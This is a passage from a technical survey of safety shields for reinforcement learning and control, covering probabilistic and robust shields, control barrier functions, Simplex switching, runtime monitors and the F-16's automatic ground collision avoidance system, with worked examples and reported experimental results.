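Suppose a policy takes an action with a 1 percent risk in each of 100 steps. A shield with a 1 percent threshold allows every action, but the chance of getting through all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so the policy fails in about 63 percent of runs. The recursion leaves out this accumulated risk because it calculates each action's risk as if the policy will act as safely as possible afterward. At the next step, the shield repeats the calculation and allows another risky action.

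*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the choice with a risk limit of 10 percent over four steps, which leaves room for one use of a risky action B. A shield could forbid B altogether, but in other systems this can block every action even though safe policies exist. It could forbid B only after the policy has used it, but then it must record past risks, and such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute. Or it could always permit B, on the grounds that the policy can still choose safe actions from then on. The overview uses this last option and accepts that a policy may use B at every step and exceed the limit.

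There is a reasonable argument for ignoring risks already taken. A driver who has survived a risky overtaking manoeuvre is in no more danger now than one who stayed in lane, so it seems arbitrary to give the first driver fewer options. But an operator who has promised customers at most one outage in a hundred days needs to limit the total risk, which a threshold on single actions can't do. Jansen and colleagues warn that under the δ-shield, a sequence of bad choices may lead to a violation with high probability. They consider rating each action by the worst that could follow it, but that can leave some states with no permitted action.

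### The two-branch example

A more elaborate shield can limit the total chance of failure, but only by interfering with some safe policies. Heck and colleagues prove this with a five-state system. A fair coin sends the system left or right, and on each side the policy can choose an action that is always safe or one that always fails. The limit on the total chance of failure is 0.5.

A policy that takes the risky action on only one side, left or right, fails in half of all runs, which is within the limit. A policy that takes it on both sides always fails. Blocking the risky action on either side would interfere with a safe policy, so a shield that allows every safe policy must permit the action on both sides. The shield then also permits the policy that always fails.

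The difficulty arises because the shield observes one run at a time, while the limit applies to all possible runs together. Once the coin has sent the system left, the left-only policy and the always-failing policy behave identically, and they differ only in what they would have done on the right. A checker that could inspect the policy's choices on both sides could distinguish them, but for a large neural network and many states, this amounts to verifying the policy, and shields were meant to make that verification unnecessary. Heck and colleagues extend the proof to every limit strictly between 0 and 1 by adding another random branch at the start.

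### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Any shield that limits total risk must therefore give something up. Heck and colleagues construct two shields that keep a running total of risk and differ in their assumptions about the branches the run did not take.

The optimistic shield assumes that the policy would have acted as safely as possible there. At each step it multiplies the extra risk of the policy's choice, compared with the safest choice, by the probability of having reached that point. It permits further risks as long as the sum of these products is at most ν − V(s₀), where ν is the limit and V(s₀) is the lowest risk achievable from the start. In the two-branch example, V(s₀) is 0. The risky action on the left adds 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5, which equals the limit, so the shield permits it. The calculation on the right is the same, so the shield permits the risky action there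 too.

The pessimistic shield assumes that the policy would have taken the most dangerous action on every other branch. It starts from the highest possible risk, here 1, and credits the policy whenever it chooses an action safer than the worst option. The policy may take a risk only while its credit is at least 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. It has no credit when it reaches the left or right side, because the coin toss involved no choice, so the shield blocks the risky action on both sides. In longer runs, a policy can earn credit with safe actions and use it later.

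A saturated shield also keeps the total within the limit, but it cannot allow even one more policy without breaking that guarantee. In the example, one saturated shield permits the risky action only on the left, and another permits it only on the right. A third permits it with probability up to 0.3 on the left and up to 0.7 on the right, and any other split that adds up to 1 also gives a saturated shield.

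| Shield | Risky action on the left | Risky action on the right | Highest chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Permitted | Permitted | 100% |
| Pessimistic | Blocked | Blocked | 0% |
| Saturated, favouring the left | Permitted | Blocked | 50% |

The optimistic shield never alters a safe policy, but it gives only a weak safety guarantee, that the choices it allows in any one run match those of some safe policy. The pessimistic shield keeps every policy within the limit and intervenes only when the choices so far match those of some unsafe policy. That condition is easy to meet, because the early choices of almost any policy could also come from an unsafe one. A saturated shield exists for every MDP and every limit, but Heck and colleagues have no general algorithm for computing one. Choosing between saturated shields is also partly a policy decision in the ordinary sense. If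 left and right stand for two groups of customers, the choice determines which group bears the risk.

Heck and colleagues work toward a saturated shield by building it from a log of the policy's choices. They start with a shield that permits only the safest actions. They then add the logged choices in order, one at a time, keeping each only if the worst policy the enlarged shield permits is still within the limit. The order matters because if the log begins with a risky choice on the left, the shield accepts it and must later refuse the same choice on the right.

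The shield can also expand to permit more choices during use, but only between runs. It must block a new risky choice the first time and permit it from the next run onwards. If it updated during a run, it would accept the risky action at once whether the coin sent the run left or right. Every run would then fail, even though each updated shield is safe on its own.

The experiments used three small grid worlds and a power-management task in which a device serves requests until its battery runs out. In the smallest grid world, a greedy policy failed in 12.5 percent of runs, well within the 20 percent limit. The classical shield still blocked 98 percent of its choices, while the shield built from a log permitted 96.8 percent. In the power-management task, the greedy policy failed in 47.9 percent of runs, against a limit of 5 percent. The additive δ-shield changed nothing. The classical shield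 prevented all failures and permitted 77.1 percent of choices. The shield built from a log permitted 84.8 percent, with failures in 5 percent of runs. Its gain over the classical shield was often smaller than this, and for a random policy in one drone-delivery world it had no gain at any of the three limits. The pessimistic shield was about as restrictive as the classical one, and the optimistic shield had no advantage over the additive δ-shield.

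These shields are slower than a simple table of permitted actions because they must solve a small optimisation problem at each decision. The prototype that updates itself between runs still handled at least 700 decisions per second in every test. That is more than fast enough for deciding how many servers to run, but far too slow for a network switch.

### Giving the policy a risk budget

The impossibility result applies to a shield that observes only the policy's actions, so it can be avoided by requiring the policy to also announce how it will divide its risk among the possible outcomes. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) extends the state with a risk budget and trains the policy on this extended state. If the safety-relevant probabilities are known, the method guarantees that the chance of ever reaching a bad state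 stays within the limit, both during and after training.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general form of the mechanism. With each action, the policy assigns a risk budget to every possible next state. Each budget must be at least the lowest risk achievable from that state, and the average of the budgets, weighted by the probability of reaching each state, can't exceed the policy's current budget.

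In the two-branch example, the policy starts with a budget of 0.5. To take the risky action only on the left, it assigns a budget of 1 to the left and 0 to the right, for an average of 0.5. A policy that takes the risky action only on the right does the reverse. The policy that always fails would need a budget of 1 on both sides, which the shield rejects before the coin is tossed. The method therefore admits every safe policy and no unsafe one. However, the shield can no longer be attached to an arbitrary finished policy, because the policy has to learn how to allocate a budget.

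*ProSh* (2025) does not assume a known model. It trains a second network, a backup critic, to estimate risk, and uses these estimates in the same kind of extended state. The guarantee therefore depends on the critic's accuracy, which is a weakness early in training, when the critic has seen little data. The theoretical results also cover only deterministic environments, in which each action has a single possible outcome.

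### When the probabilities come from data

In practice, nobody knows the exact chance of a burst of traffic. The simplest remedy is to use the observed frequency of each outcome as if it were the true probability. But suppose an action fails 5 percent of the time and the operator has tried it 20 times. There is a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) that none of those trials failed, in which case the shield treats the action as perfectly safe. The 2026 study of robust shields tested the 2025 shield with probabilities estimated this way. The 2025 shield often earned high rewards, but it frequently missed the required safety level when samples were small or moderate.

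The robust shield uses an interval for each probability. If an action has never failed in ten trials, a standard 95 percent interval for its chance of failure still reaches up to 31 percent. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper end is about 0.4 percent, and after 20,000 it is about 0.02 percent. The shield then treats the choice of probabilities as a move by an opponent, who may pick any values within the intervals. The recursion becomes:

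V(s) = min over actions a of [ max over allowed probabilities P of Σ P(s′) · V(s′) ]

This method is a compromise between the two earlier ones. The opponent can make a burst as likely as the data allow, but can't make one happen at every step. If all the intervals contain the true values, every policy the shield admits stays within the limit. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues set the overall confidence at 95 percent. That confidence has to cover all the transitions together, so each interval is wider than the ones above.

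They tested the shields on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, with from 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The robust shields met the required safety level, and with more data their rewards approached those of a shield given the true probabilities. With too few samples, the intervals for a slippery version of Pac-Man were so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Each evaluation covered only 15 episodes, repeated with three random seeds. The tests can therefore detect only large violations, so the case for the method depends mainly on the proof.

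However many samples are taken, they cannot show that an outcome is impossible, so the proof requires the operator either to know which transitions can occur or to assume a minimum probability for any that can. If the assumed minimum is one in a thousand and a burst of four jobs comes once in ten thousand steps, the model may leave out bursts. The guarantee also applies only to the system that produced the samples. When traffic patterns change, the true probabilities may move outside the intervals, and the method does not detect this.

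Hamel-De le Court and colleagues collect their samples in a simulator, where they try every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume that the policy has to collect the data itself while it learns, and that the possible transitions are known but their probabilities are not. After every 1,000 episodes, the program updates its estimates of these probabilities and uses them to compute a new shield.

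Suppose an action's estimated risk is between 10 and 30 percent, and the limit is 20 percent. A robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, so the policy never collects the data that might show the action is acceptable. An optimistic shield uses the lower figure and allows the action, which may cause accidents. Brorholt and colleagues mostly use the robust approach, but in 5 percent of steps the program chooses at random from all actions, including blocked ones. Without this exception, the policy missed better routes in two of their five environments, but the exception means the shield no longer enforces any strict limit during training. Their default method of estimating the intervals also has no statistical guarantee, although its estimates converge to the true probabilities if the policy visits every transition often enough.

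They ran each configuration 100 times. In an environment where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, an unshielded policy ended up unsafe in 99.2 percent of episodes, compared with about 4 percent for the adaptive shield. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, however, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3 percent of episodes, although the shield's threshold was 5 percent. The other aircraft moved at random, so the program needed more data to predict its movements, and most of the time the shield found no action that met the threshold. It then permitted the actions it predicted to be safest, which tended to be on routes the agent had already explored, even if an unexplored route was safer.

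The horizon mattered as much as the estimates. In one environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and one that gives more reward but carries a risk of slipping, and it must follow its choice for 100 steps. A shield that looked at most 75 steps ahead allowed the riskier road, and 40.1 percent of episodes ended in an accident. A shield that looked 100 steps ahead blocked that road and prevented all accidents, but the average reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. Near the gravity well, extending the horizon from 6 steps to 200 reduced the share of unsafe episodes from 47.1 to 1.5 percent and the reward from 24.61 to 1.24.

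### Certifying a safe set with fresh data

Counting outcomes separately for each state is impossible when the state is a continuous quantity such as speed or temperature, because the system almost never returns to exactly the same value. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes that the transition probabilities are a weighted sum of known features of the state and action. Only the weights are unknown, so data from one state also help estimate the transition probabilities in others.

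Like the dynamic program, the method works backwards from the end of the horizon. At each stage it fits the weights by least squares, predicts the chance of staying safe, and subtracts a margin that is larger where data are scarce. The result is a candidate safe set. From every state in a true safe set, some policy keeps the system inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε.

The candidate set needs a separate test because the program has searched the data for a set that looks safe. Some states may be in it only because a few lucky transitions made them look safer than they are, and checking the set against the same transitions would repeat the error. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore collect a second, independent sample under a fixed policy that doesn't depend on the first sample. The shield adopts the new set only if it passes the check on this second sample. Each later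 update needs another fresh sample, since reusing the same one would bring the problem back.

Even with a certified set, not every sequence of permitted actions is safe. Over horizons longer than one step, each permitted action is safe only if suitable actions follow it. Hashimoto and colleagues note that the N-step guarantee doesn't hold if a policy picks freely from the permitted actions at every stage. The same difficulty arises when a 1 percent threshold is applied 100 times.

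Their test used a modified version of MountainCar, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They trained two learning algorithms, a deep Q-network and SARSA, with 30 random seeds each. For each algorithm, 9 of the 30 runs stayed safe throughout training without the shield, and all 30 did with it. With the shield, the number of runs in which the car reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 for the deep Q-network and fell from 23 to 20 for SARSA. SARSA's number probably fell because the shield prevented some of the fast swings needed to climb the hill.

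Thirty safe runs out of 30 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10 percent. The test also departs from the theory, because a weighted sum of 108 features can only approximate the car's deterministic motion, and the researchers tuned the safety margin by hand instead of deriving it from the required confidence. The results suggest that the method can work in practice, but they don't confirm the guarantee. If the chosen features describe the system badly, the predictions can be wrong everywhere at once, and the margin doesn't account for this error. The method also lays a grid over the state space, which limits it to systems with a few dimensions.

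### When the shield can't see the whole state

Like worst-case shields, all these methods depend on knowing the current state. Suppose the server is at speed 1, the policy selects speed 0, and the threshold is a 2 percent risk of overflow over two steps. With two jobs waiting, the risk is 1.99 percent and the shield permits the action. With three jobs waiting, an overflow is certain. If the queue's counter reads two but there is a 10 percent chance it missed a job, the risk is 0.9 × 1.99 + 0.1 × 100, or about 11.8 percent, and the shield has to block the action.

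This calculation requires the counter's error rate. Without it, the shield must instead track the set of possible states and permit only actions that are acceptable in all of them. The 24-state server has about 17 million such sets in principle, though most of them may never occur. Tracking probabilities is harder still, because they can be divided among the states in infinitely many ways.

Carr, Jansen and colleagues developed shields for partially observed systems in 2023. According to Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, these shields also guarantee safety only if the safety-relevant dynamics are known. An operator with an unreliable counter therefore needs a model of both the traffic and the counter. If the counter fails more often than modeled, for example because it drops jobs exactly when the server is overloaded, the shield will underestimate the risk when the queue is closest to overflowing.

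## Robots, vehicles and aircraft: overriding a controller in continuous motion

The five-job queue has 24 states, so a program can check them one at a time. A moving car has infinitely many states because its position and speed vary continuously, as does the force on its brakes. A shield for such a machine therefore needs either a formula for the safe set or a method that doesn't need one. Control engineers usually call these shields safety filters or runtime assurance systems, and one has flown on fighter jets since 2014.

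### When the brakes have to come on

Suppose a learned policy drives a car straight at a wall, and the brakes can slow the car by b = 5 m/s². Stopping from speed v takes v²/(2b) metres, which is 10 metres at 10 m/s. A car 8 metres away at that speed hasn't hit anything yet, but it will, whatever the policy does. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use a similar example to separate the states that break no rule now from the smaller safe set. If d is the distance to the wall, the safe set contains the states where

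h(d, v) = d − v²/(2b) ≥ 0.

The value h is the distance left over after an emergency stop.

The Simplex architecture handles this by switching between the policy and a fallback policy, here full braking. At every step, the shield predicts the state that the policy's action would lead to. If that state is in the safe set, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over. Under full braking, the distance to the wall and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so a car in the safe set stays there.

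The shield has to act before the 10-metre mark because it checks the car only at intervals. With ten checks per second, a car travelling at 10 m/s covers one metre between checks. The minimum distance at which the shield can let the car hold that speed is therefore 11 metres from the wall, which leaves it exactly 10 metres away at the next check. If the policy accelerates at 2 m/s² instead, the car will need 10.4 metres to stop from its new speed, and the minimum rises to 11.4 metres. Brakes that take 0.2 seconds to respond add about another two metres.

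Switching like this can make the motion jerky. The shield may brake hard for a tenth of a second, return control to the learned policy because the car is safe again, and brake hard again when that policy speeds up. Hobbs and colleagues call this "chatter" and note that it wears out machinery and makes passengers uncomfortable. One remedy is to latch the switch, so that the fallback policy keeps control until a release condition holds, such as the car having stopped.

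### Barrier functions and the closest safe action

A control barrier function replaces the switch with a limit that tightens gradually. The shield permits an action only if

ḣ ≥ −α · h,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. A car with plenty of distance to spare may use it up quickly, but as h approaches zero it must use it up more and more slowly. The margin can shrink no faster than e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative.

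For the car, ḣ = −v − v·a/b, where a is the acceleration. Putting this into the condition gives an upper limit on the acceleration:

a ≤ −b + α · b · h / v.

The table shows what each shield does to a car at 10 m/s when the policy chooses to hold its speed. Accelerations are in m/s², and the switch checks ten times per second.

| Distance to the wall | Simplex switch | Barrier, α = 5 | Barrier, α = 1 |
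|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 m | 0 | 0 | −2.5 |
| 12 m | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| 11 m | 0 | −2.5 | −4.5 |
| 10.5 m | −5 | −3.75 | −4.75 |
| 10 m | −5 | −5 | −5 |

A small α makes the shield act early and gently, while a large one makes it act late and abruptly. Neither setting requires more braking than the car can produce, because the limit never falls below −5 while h is at least zero. This depends on the choice of h. If the engineer had assumed brakes of 8 m/s², the shield would at some point require a deceleration that the car can't produce. Hobbs and colleagues say the key challenge of the method is finding a large safe set in which an acceptable action always exists.

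The function also has to include the speed. With h = d, the rate of change is −v, which doesn't depend on the acceleration, so the condition doesn't determine how hard to brake. Extensions called exponential and high-order barrier functions deal with this problem.

When an action has several components, such as steering and braking, the shield has to choose among many safe corrections. It usually picks the projection, the safe action closest to the policy's choice, by solving a small optimisation problem at every step:

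minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α · h(x),

where x is the state and u the action. For many machines the condition is linear in u. If there is only one condition, of the form g · u ≤ c, and the actuators' own limits don't matter, the answer is a formula:

u = u_policy − [max(0, g · u_policy − c) / ‖g‖²] · g.

The formula leaves a safe action unchanged and otherwise removes just enough of the component that points toward danger. For example, *CBF-RL* (2025), a method for training robots with barrier functions, treats the robot and the obstacle as circles, sets h to the gap between them, and lets the policy choose the robot's velocity directly. Suppose the obstacle is straight ahead, the gap is 0.3 metres and α is 1. The robot may then approach at no more than 0.3 m/s. If the policy chooses 1 m/s forward and 0.5 m/s sideways, the projection cuts the forward speed to 0.3 m/s and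 keeps the sideways speed, so the robot moves around the obstacle. If the policy chooses to go straight ahead, the robot approaches ever more slowly and gets stuck, because the barrier function prevents the collision without finding a way around.

### Simulating the fallback before allowing an action

For a walking robot or an aircraft near mountains, nobody may be able to write down h. A predictive shield avoids the formula by testing each action in a model:

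1. Apply the policy's action for one step.
2. From the resulting state, simulate the fallback policy for a fixed time.
3. Allow the action only if the simulated run breaks no rule and ends in a state that is safe indefinitely, such as standing still.

The end condition in step 3 matters because a simulation that ends too early can miss a collision. If a car is 9 metres from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, one second of full braking leaves it 1.5 metres from the wall, still moving at 5 m/s. A one-second simulation contains no collision, although the car needs another 2.5 metres to stop. The shield must either simulate the full two seconds or check that the end state is in a known safe set. For machines that can't stand still, engineers use other end states. Hobbs and colleagues mention circling patterns for fixed-wing aircraft and safe orbits for spacecraft.

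With this design, the fallback policy doesn't need its own proof. A neural network can propose escape plans as long as the shield checks each one before relying on it. If the network finds no acceptable plan at the next step, the machine follows the last one that passed. However, the shield has to run the simulation while the machine is moving, and prediction errors grow with the length of the plan.

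A common shortcut is to simulate the policy and switch to a fallback controller if the simulation ends in a violation. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, show with counterexamples that this is unsafe, because the fallback may take over in a state from which it can't recover. With a half-second look-ahead, a car driving towards a wall at a constant 10 m/s triggers the switch only 5 metres away, and still hits the wall at about 7 m/s under full braking.

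### Learning the constraint from data

All three methods need a model of the machine. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, proposed a shield that learns the part of the model it needs. They intended it for physical systems such as robots and data-centre cooling units, whose operators may have plenty of records but no good equations.

Let c(s) be a measured quantity that must stay below a limit C. The method assumes that one action changes it in an approximately linear way:

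c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s) · a.

A neural network learns the sensitivities g(s) from recorded states and actions. Once the policy is running, a final "safety layer" uses a formula similar to the one above to replace each action with the closest one for which the predicted value stays below C.

Suppose a robot arm has extended 0.95 metres, the limit is 1 metre, and the learned sensitivities of the extension to two motor commands are 0.1 and 0.05. The policy outputs commands of 1 and 0.5, which give a predicted extension of 1.075 metres. The projection reduces the commands to 0.4 and 0.2, which brings the prediction to exactly 1 metre.

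The formula is very fast, but it is exact only if at most one limit matters at a time. The layer also predicts only one step ahead. Braking changes the car's position in the next tenth of a second by only a few centimetres, so a layer that limits position would brake far too late to avoid the wall. The layer works better when the limited quantity responds quickly to the action, or when the limit includes a wide margin. Because g is an estimate, the layer gives no guarantee in states unlike those in the data.

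### The F-16's ground collision system

The strongest evidence from physical machines comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which overrides the human pilot of a fighter jet to prevent it from flying into the ground when the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted. Such crashes account for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed the system with NASA and Lockheed Martin.

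Auto GCAS is a Simplex switch with a predictive monitor. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a 2009 flight-test presentation by Skoog, describes how it works. The computer continually predicts the path of a single escape manoeuvre, which consists of a short delay, a roll to wings level, a pull-up at five times the force of gravity, and a climb. It also scans a digital terrain map and keeps only the highest point in each band of distance, which simplifies the comparison and errs on the safe side. When the predicted path comes too close to this terrain profile, the autopilot flies the manoeuvre.

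Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 case in which a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor radioed three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, the system rolled the jet level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

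An experimental F-16 had made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries with over 40 evaluation pilots before the final test project began. The project's engineers simulated every run first. In the early flights toward a mountain, the recovery began at least four seconds before it would have been too late. The engineers then shortened that margin to three, two and finally 1.5 seconds, stopping earlier if the crew became uncomfortable. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010) reports 103 flights in this phase, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 141 flight hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries.

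The official counts of crashes prevented differ slightly, probably because they date from different times. An AFRL article lists 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, the latest in July 2020. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, with more than 600 F-16s equipped. AFRL also states that the system can prevent 98 percent of such crashes. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading it in May 2026, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

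These numbers come from the system's developers and owners, and each one rests on a judgment that the pilot would otherwise have crashed. That judgment is hard to doubt in the 2016 case. It is less clear whether the system's record would carry over to learned policies. The escape manoeuvre works the same way whether a pilot or a neural network is flying, but pilots try to stay away from the ground, so the system rarely has to act. A neural network might fly along the edge of the envelope for hours, and would then depend on the shield far more often than any pilot has. Pilots can also help with the recovery, and Lockheed Martin reports that the student woke up during it and pulled harder.

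### Robots on the ground

Barrier-function shields already run on robots. The Robotarium, a collection of small robots that researchers use remotely, uses one to keep the robots apart. Hobbs and colleagues list other applications to two-wheeled balancing robots, exoskeletons and robot arms.

*CBF-RL* compares several ways of combining a barrier function with training: adding it to the reward, correcting actions during training, doing both, and keeping or removing the shield afterwards. It argues for removing the shield on real robots because their position estimates are noisy, which makes a shield that relies on them hard to use. A policy trained with the barrier function can learn to choose safe actions directly from the noisy measurements. Removing the shield may well be the better engineering choice for a robot whose collisions are minor, but it gives up the shield's safety guarantee.

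*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026), which deals with legged robots, points out that executing the corrected action puts the robot in situations the policy would not have produced by itself, and that many methods don't train the policy for them. Other work from 2026 extends the approach to machines that are harder to control. *Shield-Loco* (2026) applies predictive shields to walking policies, and *FAITH* (2026), a method for machines with many joints and sensors, includes humanoid test cases and hardware experiments. These are research prototypes and have far less service history than the F-16's system.

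### Learned switches and selective shields in simulation

The rule that decides when to switch to a fallback can be learned. In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020) trained such a rule for a simulated six-rotor drone that had to stay inside a box of airspace. The fallback was to cut the motors and open a parachute. Random winds pushed the unprotected drone out of the box in about a quarter of flights. Training used a penalty of 1 for leaving the box and a smaller, adjustable penalty for opening the parachute.

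Training failed at first because opening the parachute ends the flight, and a program that explores by opening it in 1 percent of steps would complete fewer than one in a hundred 500-step flights. Early versions learned to open it every time. Lazarus and colleagues solved this by starting from flights recorded under a simple rule that opens the parachute whenever the drone comes within a set distance of the boundary.

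The final rule consistently beat that simple one, keeping the drone inside the box more often for a given rate of parachute use. It is also easy to inspect, since it is a weighted sum of nine quantities such as distance, speed and wind. But the simple rule was easy to beat, because it uses distance alone and so treats a drone flying along the boundary like one heading straight for it. A rule based on stopping distance, like the car's, would have been a fairer comparison. The tests also covered only one mission, and the learned rule has no safety proof.

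Miller and colleagues try to learn a switching rule with a safety guarantee. They adjust the reward so that, in a deterministic model, the best rule is certain to be safe if its total reward is not negative. In most of their simulated vehicle scenarios, the learned rule left the untrusted controller in charge for significantly longer than existing methods did. However, the guarantee applies only to the best possible rule, which ordinary training may not find.

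A shield can also be too slow. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 250 policies on each of two simulated navigation tasks and examined the best five. In the simpler task, none of the five collided in 100 random trials, but a verification program found situations in which each would. With a shield there were no collisions, but each run took 31 to 40 times as much computing time. Most of that computation was unnecessary, because the shield changed only 5 to 11 percent of the actions.

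Their solution is to find out beforehand where the policy needs no shield. A program divides the possible inputs into regions, and the verification tool Marabou proves that in some of them the policy never chooses an unsafe action. The shield then runs only in the remaining regions. Verification took about two hours per policy and reduced the computing time to between 13 and 22 times that of an unshielded run. In the second task, a robot navigating without a map, the computing time fell from about 4.5 times that of an unshielded run to between 1.5 and 3.6 times. There the researchers relied on sampling instead of proof, so the second result lacks the formal guarantee.

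Unlike an ordinary shield, a verification-guided shield depends on a proof about one particular network, so it needs a new proof after every change to that network.

### Interventions nobody needed

Users may switch off a shield that interferes too often. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to disable Auto GCAS. Its designers therefore ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering.

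A 1995 study measured when an automatic recovery would interfere with a pilot. Pilots dived toward the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From these runs, the researchers derived a threshold of 1.5 seconds. If the system waits until fewer than 1.5 seconds remain before recovery becomes impossible, an alert pilot would already have reacted, so the intervention isn't a nuisance. By the same measure, the car's cautious barrier setting, which starts to brake at 20 metres, acts one second before the last possible moment.

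More escape routes also reduce needless interventions. An aircraft that can only pull up must do so early in front of a steep mountain, while one that can also turn left or right can wait until the last of the three routes is about to close. In NASA's tests on small drones, software with several routes performed noticeably better than software with one, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *NASA Successfully Test Auto GCAS on Small UAVs* (2012). *Multi-Path Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for Performance Limited Aircraft* (Gahan, 2019) flight-tested the same idea for aircraft that can't climb as steeply as a fighter. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) instead adapts a barrier function to the flight conditions.

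Pilots can also choose between a normal mode and one with smaller buffers for low flying, or turn the system off. Giving a trained pilot these choices is reasonable, but an operator who turns off a neural network's shield because it interrupts too often is left with an unverified policy.

### When the sensors are wrong

Suppose the car's speed reading may be off by 0.5 m/s and its distance reading by 0.5 metres. A car measured at 10 m/s may be moving at 10.5 m/s and need about 11 metres to stop, and the wall may be half a metre closer than measured. The shield must therefore brake at a measured distance of about 11.5 metres instead of 10, before allowing for the interval between checks. Adding a margin works as long as the error has a known limit.

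Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, simulated an aircraft that steers along a runway using a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. The network was trained on images from clear mornings. When rain began, its estimates became useless and the aircraft left the runway in all 20 runs.

The FAA VAIL project's *GCAS Introduction* explains that Auto GCAS disables itself if it can't verify its orientation sensors, because it might otherwise pull the jet into the ground. This makes sense with a pilot on board, but a driverless vehicle needs some other way to stay safe when its main sensors fail.

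Sinha and colleagues give the vehicle a fallback that doesn't use the camera, and a runtime monitor that detects when the camera is unreliable. The monitor uses an anomaly score, which rises when an image looks unlike the training data. To set the alarm threshold, they collect test runs in which the vision system failed and note the score at the moment of each failure. They set the threshold low enough that nearly all of those failures would have triggered the alarm.

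With n recorded failures, the chance of a violation during a run is at most δ + 1/(n + 1), where δ is the share of failures that the operator allows the alarm to miss. To limit the total risk to 5 percent with 99 recorded failures, the operator sets δ to 4 percent. With fewer than 20 recorded failures, a 5 percent limit is possible only if the alarm always sounds. The bound holds even if the anomaly score is poor, but a poor score causes more false alarms.

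The method needs far less data than retraining the network would. But the bound assumes that future failures resemble the recorded ones, so an operator who has collected failures in rain can't count on the same protection in snow. If the failures differ, the risk grows by a term that nobody can calculate without further assumptions.

### When there is no safe fallback

Landing is a sensible fallback for a delivery drone whose camera has failed, unless the drone is above a busy road. Many designs assume that some emergency action is always available, and Sinha and colleagues show how this assumption can fail.

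Their own method plans two routes at every step, one toward the goal and one that reaches a safe place using only the sensors that still work when the camera fails. Both routes must begin with the same action, so if the monitor sounds an alarm, the vehicle has already taken the first step of its emergency plan and continues with it.

In the simulation, the drone had to cross a strip of ground where it must not land. It slowed down before the strip and crossed only after it had found a way to reach the far side without its camera. With a comparison controller that looked for an emergency plan only after the camera failed, the drone came down on the strip. In a second test, the drone's vision failed during landing. It crashed when its controller had no emergency plan, but with the two-route method it aborted the landing and flew away. These tests used a two-dimensional drone model and a monitor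 that detected failures perfectly, so they evaluate only the planning.

Planning ahead can't help if two dangers require opposite responses. A jet that dives to avoid another aircraft may hit the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to handle this. An integrated system checks every manoeuvre against all the dangers at once, which gives better solutions but costs much more to develop. A modular system has a separate monitor and escape manoeuvre for each danger and deals with the most urgent danger first. It is easier to verify and extend, but it may break a less important rule, for example by leaving its permitted airspace to avoid the ground.

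### What the guarantees presuppose

The first requirement is to know the dynamics, meaning how the machine responds to its controls. If the brakes deliver only 4 m/s² on a wet road, a car that starts braking at 10 metres hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s, although the shield did what the proof required. Designing for the wet road raises the stopping distance to 12.5 metres and makes the car brake earlier on dry days too. Hobbs and colleagues describe the general form of this remedy, which adds a disturbance to the model and requires safety for every value the disturbance can take. The engineer then has to know the disturbance's limits instead of its exact value.

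The shield also needs a measurement of everything that affects the recovery. For the car on a level road, speed and distance may be enough. On a hill the slope matters too, and a shield without a slope measurement has to be designed for the steepest hill the car could be on.

Finally, some controller must be able to recover from every state in the safe set and keep the machine safe afterward for as long as necessary. Pulling up suits an F-16 well because the jet has power to spare and there is usually nothing above it. Even so, its designers had to prevent the automatic pull-up from activating during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when the nose is too high relative to the airflow. In those conditions the manoeuvre could cause an accident, so the pilot alone is responsible for avoiding the ground.

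## Experiments in games and simulators: what a shield does to learning

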